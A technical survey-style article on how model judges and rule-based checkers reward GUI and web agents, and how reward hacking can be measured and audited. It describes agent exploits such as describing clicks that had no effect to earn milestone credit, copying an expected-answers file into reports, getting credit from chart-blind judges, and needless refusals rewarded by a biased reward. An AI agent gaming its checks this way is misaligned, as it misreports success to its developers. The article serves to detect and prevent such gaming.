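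Hu and colleagues write in their survey that WebRL trains its judge on the policy's own rollouts, and that this couples reward updates to the changing policy. The first claim is partly right, because the judge's 12,200 training rollouts came from both WebRL agents and the methods they were compared with. The second has no support in the WebRL paper. Qi and colleagues describe one round of judge training, and in their account of each phase they update the agent and its critic but not the judge. The critic, a value model like PPO's, learns from the judge's verdicts, so it cannot correct them.

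WebRL's judge is therefore best described as a frozen judge trained on relevant rollouts. That training may well have helped, since the judge's data already included some of the agent's typical mistakes. But the tasks and the agent's behaviour kept changing afterwards, and the paper gives no accuracy figures by phase.

On the 165 test tasks, which have rule-based checks, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 20.6% after imitation training to 42.4% after reinforcement learning. On the map website, however, success rose and then fell. Qi and colleagues suspect that the agent got worse there as it improved on two other sites, but an exploit that worked only on maps could produce the same curve.

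WebRL also saves accepted rollouts and reuses some of them in later phases, which prevents the agent from forgetting old skills. Without this store, performance declined over time. But a false success that enters the store can keep reinforcing the same mistake. Anyone who adds a refreshed judge to such a system should have it rescore the stored rollouts, or the old judge's errors will remain in the training data.

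### Limiting how far the agent can move

If a frozen judge becomes unreliable because the agent changes, one remedy is to limit the change, usually with a KL penalty. This penalty lowers the reward as the policy's choices become more probable than they were under a reference policy. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

Qi and colleagues use such a penalty to prevent forgetting and overfitting, and they don't present it as a defence against reward hacking. It could still act as one. In a simplified case with a single choice between an exploit and everything else, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty satisfies

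new odds of the exploit = reference odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the exploit's advantage in average reward. Suppose the agent uses the exploit 2% of the time, the exploit always earns 1, and everything else earns 0.4 on average, so that d is 0.6. With β at 1, the exploit's share rises to 3.6% and stays there however long training continues. With β at 0.1, it rises to 89%.

A strong penalty against a fixed reference can therefore keep a rare exploit rare. WebRL, however, replaces its reference at each phase with the policy from the previous phase, so the penalty slows the exploit's growth but doesn't permanently limit it. If the rewards stay the same and each phase reaches the balance point, the exploit's share at β = 1 grows to 29% after five phases and 89% after ten.

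Limiting policy change slows the learning of correct methods just as it slows the learning of exploits. A newly discovered correct method that starts at 2% and earns the same reward would also stop at 3.6% under a fixed reference, because the formula contains only the reward and the reference policy. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no limit on policy change based only on the policy and the checker can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Such a limit may still help in particular cases, especially when the exploit is rare at the start and good behaviour is already common.

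The experiments provide little evidence of how well this works for GUI agents. Qi and colleagues found that performance suffered when β was as low as 0.01. Performance also suffered when β was 1 or more and they did not reuse old rollouts. These tests covered a single phase and measured only real success, so they don't show whether the penalty reduced false successes. In another ablation, the version without the penalty also replaced reinforcement learning with plain imitation of successful rollouts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

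Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and still observed overoptimisation. The SeekJudge and OpenWebRL runs had no penalty, yet the agents trained with some judges in those projects showed little sign of hacking, so omitting the penalty evidently doesn't make hacking inevitable. Repeating the CUAJudge run with a penalty would show whether it reduces the 25-point unconfirmed gain.

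### Revising the milestones but not the verdict

Developers can also update only part of the reward. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained phone agents with ADMIRE, which adds rewards for milestones such as "Search button clicked" to a reward for completing the task. A language model writes the milestones from a successful rollout. When the agent finds a better route, such as using a search bar instead of scrolling, the model revises the milestones to match.

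ADMIRE still gives a separate pass/fail reward for completing the task, based on the actual outcome. Only rollouts that pass can change the milestones, so a rollout that fails because it left a file unsaved cannot affect them. If a vision-language model decided which rollouts had succeeded, one false success could rewrite the milestones, and the agent would then earn extra reward for each step of the exploit. Zheng and colleagues have not tested ADMIRE on tasks without a rule-based check.

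The milestone rewards are easier to exploit. A text-matching model compares a description of each action with the next milestone and gives a reward if they are similar enough. If the agent writes that description, it could get the reward by describing a click that had no effect. Every step in a failed rollout also gets partial credit for the milestones reached, so an agent could collect reward without finishing the task. The team reduces the weight of these rewards as training proceeds, though an ablation without this reduction did about as well.

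ADMIRE's evaluation comes closest to comparing fixed and refreshed rewards for GUI agents. The table shows success rates (%) with milestones people wrote once and milestones the model kept revising.

| Agent | Benchmark | Fixed milestones | Revised milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | AndroidWorld | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MobileMiniWob++ | 55.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidWorld | 41.4 | 44.0 |
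| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MobileMiniWob++ | 63.0 | 61.1 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that revised milestones are consistently better, but the larger agent did worse with them on MobileMiniWob++, and each of their leads on AndroidWorld amounts to three of 116 tasks. People wrote the fixed milestones and a model wrote the revised ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision. Freezing the model's first list would have done so. The result also concerns only intermediate rewards, so it doesn't show whether to update a judge that decides if the task succeeded.

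### Correcting the prompt before training starts

The robotics study *From Demonstrations to Rewards* shows how much a judge can improve before the agent takes any steps. In all five runs, the nut-assembly agent described earlier earned rising rewards but never completed the task. The judge, which received video of each attempt, often classified the attempt as a success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut.

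The team's remedy, Demo2Reward, revises the judge's instruction using a few demonstrations by an expert:

1. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments. Clips that end before the task is complete count as failures.
2. A second model reads the current instruction and examples of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction.
3. The team keeps the new instruction if it improves the judge's score on the clips, and repeats the process 100 times.

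Policies trained with the revised instructions did better than those trained with other vision-language rewards, both in simulation and on a real robot. But Demo2Reward keeps the instruction fixed once the policy begins to learn, so the judge is better but still frozen. The failed examples it uses are all unfinished versions of successful attempts, so they can teach the judge not to accept a task too early but don't show tricks that a policy might invent later.

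The score also favours very strict judges, because it adds the share of failures rejected to only 0.01 times the share of successes accepted. A judge that accepts every success and 2% of failures scores 0.99, while one that rejects everything scores 1.00, even though it gives the agent nothing to learn from. The team found that the search could get stuck on an instruction that makes the judge this strict, so it runs the search several times from different starting points and keeps the best result.

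The same idea would be easy to try with GUI agents. Cutting a successful rollout just before the agent clicks "Save" produces a failure with a reliable label, if the program doesn't save automatically.

### GUI projects that train the judge and the agent together

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to updating a GUI judge as the agent changes. In *UI-Genie*, they retrained a phone agent and its reward model over three rounds with increasingly difficult tasks, and both improved. They first trained the reward model on 458,000 examples based on human demonstrations, including successful rollouts they had deliberately cut short. The agent's exploration later added 59,000 more.

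The labels for these new examples came largely from the reward model's own verdicts. If it accepted a rollout, every step counted as correct. If it rejected one, the agent tried five continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if the reward model accepted any of them. This rule makes false acceptances more likely. If the model accepts 10% of failures at random, it will accept at least one of five failed continuations 41% of the time. The older examples, which make up 89% of the data, probably limited the damage. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent on selected rollouts, which gives it less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses than online reinforcement learning would.

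The 2026 projects also leave open whether to freeze the judge or retrain it as the agent changes. *MagicGUI-RMS* (Honor Device, 2026) describes reward models that find an agent's mistakes, propose better actions and feed them back into training. It presents this loop mainly as a way to improve the agent. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) keeps the training procedure fixed and changes only the judge, which is a good design for comparing judges. Its own judge, which adapts its criteria to each task but not to changes in the agent, raised an agent's success from 19.7% to 23.9%, the best result of the four judges compared.

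A judge doesn't always become less reliable as the agent learns. In the training runs described earlier, the unconfirmed gain stayed small with SeekJudge's frozen calibrator, and CUAJudge's precision dipped but then recovered in Xue and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues trained OpenWebRL's distilled judge on rollouts from online training, but they did not compare it with a judge trained on older rollouts.

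*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robots, argues that a single correction to the judge stops working after the next round of training, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge still gets wrong. If the same is true of GUI agents, developers would have to keep collecting labels throughout training.

A direct test would need three runs with the same agent and tasks. In the first, the judge would stay frozen. In the second, it would be retrained periodically on newly labelled rollouts. In the third, it would also stay frozen, but would receive the same number of extra labels before the agent's training began. Without the third run, the retrained judge might do better only because it had more data. An independent check would need to score the rollouts from all three runs, since the judges' own scores would not be comparable.

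## Auditing the judge and the checker

Scoring rollouts twice helps only if the second scorer is sound. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge and a large set of rule-based checks and found serious faults in both. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data, and their September post promotes the company's method of building graders. But the results are easier to believe because many of the faults were in Scale's own graders.

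### Faults behind a good score

The tests used 38 office tasks from Scale's training dataset, in fields such as finance, law and engineering. The team's production judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If these scores formed a GRPO group, the advantages would be about −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02. Training would then favour one route over another that produced the same file.

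A model judge can score the same input differently even at temperature zero, the setting that should make its answers repeatable. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, at this setting. When the judge scored the same input twice, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks.

Scale's judge also made a more exploitable mistake on a financial memo. The software that prepared the memo for judging extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge wrote that it could not verify the chart data, but marked the chart items correct. An agent trained with this judge could get credit for its charts regardless of what they showed. Similarly, GUI judges that receive only the last few screenshots cannot see what was on earlier screens.

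The memo, a reference answer known to be correct, scored only 0.5 overall. After the team added a vision model to read the charts, it scored 0.98. The new version also caught a real error in another memo, where a bar showed a loss as a gain, and gave that memo 0.35.

The rule-based checks did no better. The team used coding models to write 603 of them, and the reference answers got full marks on all 603. The team then changed the most important number in each of the 38 deliverables, the kind of error that would make a real document useless. None of them failed. The score stayed at 1.0 for 25 of them. For the other 13, a check caught the wrong number, but the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because that check was averaged with many other items.

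Shi and colleagues also report that the checks agreed with their judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. We can infer little about leniency from this, because a check that passed everything would have agreed on 100%.

### Corruption tests

Changing the key number is an example of a corruption test, in which a tester takes a correct result, makes it wrong in one respect and sees whether the scorer rejects it. Programmers use the same idea, called mutation testing, to find out whether a test suite would notice a bug. Zhang and colleagues use four kinds of test case:

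- The reference solution must pass.
- An attempt that does nothing must fail.
- A near miss, such as the reference solution with one step removed or one value slightly off, must fail.
- A harmless variation, such as the reference solution with an extra lookup, must pass.

On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the official check handled every case correctly for 89 of 146 tasks. For another 33, it rejected the attempt that did nothing but caught, on average, only 53% of the near misses. The remaining 24 tasks needed no change to the database, and on 23 of them an agent that did nothing got full marks.

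A corrupted solution can still be correct, so a person has to review unexpected verdicts. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 shortened or corrupted solutions. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement, so the tests had wrongly accepted 10. The tester's expectations can also be wrong. In a held-out test of the checker in *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing computer-use agents, 8 of 10 results matched the predictions. One mismatch was correct behaviour that the prediction had left out, and the other was a fault in the test software.

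Testers should also add unrequested actions to correct runs and see whether the checker still accepts them. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code, and WorkArena, where they fill in business forms in a browser. The checks accepted none of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work. But in all six tasks of the two kinds affected, AppWorld's check passed runs that sent the same payment request twice or queued the same song twice. WorkArena's check, when called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field.

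Abrich chose the edits after reading the checks' source code, so these counts are not estimates of how often agents make such mistakes. The AppWorld errors were easy to fix, since a test that counted the new records rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. A run with a duplicate payment request earns the same reward as a correct run, so training would neither encourage nor discourage the duplicate. If the judge also missed it, both J and G would count the run as a success.

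A corruption test can miss a weakness if the whole result changes consistently. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes 135 checks for long computer workflows, 76 of which referred only to values computed during the run. If an agent copies the wrong revenue figure into a spreadsheet and then into a report, such a check may accept both because they agree. The remedy was to compare the final outputs with known correct values.

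Testing a judge that reads screenshots requires screenshots that match the corrupted result. A tester can replay a successful rollout on a fresh machine, skip the save or type one wrong total, and record the new screens. Altering only the file on disk, while keeping the original screenshots, tests whether the judge inspects the machine at all.

### Hard gates and rubrics

A hard gate is a pass-or-fail test on a core requirement. An agent that fails it fails the whole task, so a high average can't make up for a fatal error. Suppose a judge scores memos on 20 equally weighted items. One agent gets the headline figure right but misses two formatting items, and scores 0.90. Another gets everything right except the headline figure, and scores 0.95. Training would favour the second agent unless a gate on the headline figure reduced its score to 0.

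Shi and colleagues at Scale recommend gates for the core facts and graded items for the rest, so the agent still gets useful feedback on long tasks. But if every attempt in a group fails the gate and gets 0, GRPO learns nothing from the group, however good some of the attempts were. A faulty gate is also worse than a faulty item, because it sets the whole score to 0. On a scheduling task in OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark with longer tasks, Scale found that an agent that booked the meeting successfully, but with a slight difference in format or timing, could get the same zero as an agent that never tried.

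In *WebGym*, GPT-4o writes a rubric for each web task in advance, breaking the task into groups of facts, and a rollout earns a reward only if the judge finds every group satisfied. One task was to list the foods that a diet called Whole30 eliminates and explain why. Without the rubric, the judge accepted an answer that listed the foods and gave some general reasons. With the rubric, the judge rejected it because it did not give a reason for each food group and the screenshots did not support the reasons it did give. The human annotator had also rejected the rollout.

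WebGym tested judging with rubrics on 80 human-labeled rollouts, using GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-27B as judges. The rubrics raised accuracy and precision for all three. Recall fell for GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, for Qwen3-VL-8B, because some rubrics were too strict. WebGym considers the gains worth the lower recall for reinforcement learning.

The test includes only about 40 rollouts that WebGym's own judge accepted, so if precision were 80%, its standard error would be about 6 points. The team chose the rollouts so that the judge had accepted nearly half at each difficulty level. If the judge accepts fewer than half in training, this selection overstates recall, because missed successes are among the rejected rollouts, which the sample underrepresents. The team also did not compare agents trained with and without the rubric, so we don't know whether the rubric reduces hacking.

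### A weak rubric is not proof of cheating

An audit can find a fault in a scoring rubric without finding an agent that exploited it. In one of Scale's tasks, the agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. Most of the reward came from matching expected files, and the same figures earned credit in all three documents. An agent could have scored well by reproducing the expected values without cleaning any data. To fix this, Scale recomputed the results from what the agent submitted and counted each figure once.

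On another task, an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers and copied the text into its reports, which passed. Because the reports were correct, the copying could be detected only from the record of the agent's actions.

Developers should repair the rubric in response to the first finding and flag the rollout in response to the second. Shi and colleagues warn against treating a weak rubric as proof that an agent cheated. Attributing the behaviour to training would also require evidence that it became more common over the run.

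### Three measures of hacking

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, offer ways to quantify such a change. Their tasks are not GUI tasks. In most of the experiments, a vision-language model receives an image and a question and has to decide whether to answer or refuse on safety grounds. Others involve questions about charts. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, serves as the reference judge and compares outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The team defines three main measures:

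- The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained model's outputs that the reference judge labels as hacking, for example a needless refusal.
- The *reward-oracle gap* is the average change in quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, between the model before reinforcement learning and the model after it. A negative value means that the outputs got worse.
- The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the hacking rate among only those cases where the training reward prefers the new output to the old one.

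The table shows results for the smallest and largest models with two rewards. The outcome-only reward depends only on whether the model refused. The penalty for refusing a harmless question is half the penalty for answering a risky one, so this reward encourages refusal. The answer-aware reward adds credit for words that appear in a reference answer.

| Reward | Model size | Reward hacking rate (%) | Reward-oracle gap |
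|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 2B | 42.6 | −0.98 |
| Outcome-only | 32B | 18.3 | −0.64 |
| Answer-aware | 2B | 25.5 | +0.21 |
| Answer-aware | 32B | 11.9 | +0.22 |

Larger models hacked less, but with the outcome-only reward even the 32B model gave a worse response than before training in 54.9% of cases. With the answer-aware reward, the 32B model improved on average, but 26.4% of its responses got worse, which the average alone would not show. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 did not prevent the hacking in these runs.

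Rewarding the model for naming objects in the image, as checked by keyword matching, raised the hacking rate by 2 to 3 points at every model size. On the chart questions, using a model to check whether the answer fitted the image lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but the two comparisons differed in task as well as verifier.

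In a stress test, models could earn a large reward by answering any question with one exact refusal sentence. The hacking rate across model sizes was 48% to 53% with the GRPO training algorithm and 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related algorithm. With DAPO, another algorithm, the rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for an 8B model.

The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall hacking rate in several settings, including all four in the table. This shows that the reward rose disproportionately on bad outputs. Yao and colleagues also take it as evidence that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but the measure does not require the old output to have been good. If the model refused needlessly both before and after training, and the second refusal scored slightly higher, the case counts as newly rewarded. Showing that a failure is new would require labeling the old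 output too.

For GUI agents, newly rewarded rollouts are a good place to look for reward hacking. With a yes-or-no judge, these are the rollouts it accepts on tasks where it rejected the agent's earlier attempts. Choosing the reference judge needs more thought, because Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 45% of failed GUI rollouts in Sun and colleagues' tests.

### An audit procedure

These methods fit together into an audit that a team could run on most GUI projects:

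1. Save rollouts from the start of training and from several later points. Score them with the training judge and with an independent check that has no influence on the reward, as Wan and colleagues did on OSWorld.
2. Draw a random sample of accepted rollouts and a smaller one of rejected rollouts at each point. Add a separate sample of newly rewarded ones.
3. Have people label the samples without knowing the judge's verdict or the stage of training.
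4. Corrupt some of the confirmed successes, and test both the judge and the independent check on them.
5. Repeat all of this as training proceeds, and add each new trick to the corruption tests.

Auditors should keep the newly rewarded sample separate from the random samples because it is meant to contain more false successes than usual. They can use it to find the agent's tricks, and use the random samples to estimate how common false successes are.

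The random samples also make it possible to estimate the unconfirmed gain on live websites, where no rule-based check exists. The numbers below are invented.

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Judged pass rate, J | 40% | 70% |
| Accepted rollouts that people confirm | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Rejected rollouts that people consider successes | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Estimated checked pass rate, G | 44% | 59% |

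The later figure for G is 80% of the 70% that the judge accepted, plus 10% of the 30% it rejected. J rose by 30 points and G by 15, so the unconfirmed gain is 15 points, with a standard error of about 4. This took 300 human labels, which most training projects can afford.

### How far to trust the labels

Blind labelling keeps the judge's verdict from influencing annotators, but they miss errors. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, at least two annotators labelled each of 106 web rollouts before and after seeing a model judge's reasoning. They disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the rollouts when working blind. After reading the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One annotator said they had given too much credit to work that looked mostly right,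 such as a search for the cheapest used Porsche that applied every filter correctly but picked the wrong car.

Some of those changes may reflect deference to the judge, although most seem to have corrected real mistakes. A sensible compromise is to have the annotator label the rollout blind, then read a strong judge's reasons for rejecting it and label it again, with both labels kept. That judge should not be the one used in training, because its reasons may repeat the error that the agent exploits.

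Even published expert labels may be wrong. The same team re-examined 30 rollouts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and considered 8 of them failures. One expert did this review using the team's own guidelines, so the disagreement may partly reflect a stricter definition of success.

Models can reduce the human labelling that an audit needs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, had two models from different companies review 150 rollouts that benchmarks had scored as failures. People who hadn't seen the models' answers then labelled all 74 rollouts on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The audit found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Of the 57 rollouts from OSWorld, 8 were real successes and 2 came from broken tasks.

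Errors like these lower G. The sample contained no accepted rollouts, so it provides no evidence about false successes. To look for those with the same method, people would need to review more cases where the models agree, because different judges tend to accept the same false successes.

### How many rollouts to read

Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen accepted rollouts and find no false successes. The true rate could still be about 3%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the limit for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. If a share p of accepted rollouts are false, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

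p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Rollouts read, none false | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the reviewers find two false successes in 100, the upper limit rises to about 6%. The limit assumes that reviewers recognise every false success they read. If they recognise only 70%, the upper limit after finding none in 100 is about 4.2%. It is better to read one rollout from each of many tasks, because eight attempts at the same task are not eight independent samples.

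The timing of the sampled rollouts matters as much as their number. Suppose a trick appears only in the last tenth of training, where it accounts for 20% of accepted rollouts, and the judge accepts rollouts at about the same rate throughout. The trick then makes up 2% of accepted rollouts over the whole run, and a random sample of 100 of them would miss it 13% of the time. A sample of 20 accepted rollouts from the last tenth would miss it about 1% of the time. A single labelled set, even one as large as the 300 rollouts ByteDance used for UI-TARS-2's judge, therefore cannot replace repeated smaller samples.

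Part of the repeated audit can be automated. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses a model to look for reward hacking in the rollouts after each experiment. The team adds newly found tricks to the model's instructions. It accepts an update only if the model catches at least 95% of known hacking cases and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean ones, among other conditions.

A 5% false alarm rate is high when hacking is rare. If 1% of rollouts contain a trick, about 84% of flagged rollouts would be clean, so people still have to read them before anyone changes the reward. The 95% detection rate applies only to tricks the team already knows, which is a good reason to keep reading some rollouts the model did not flag.
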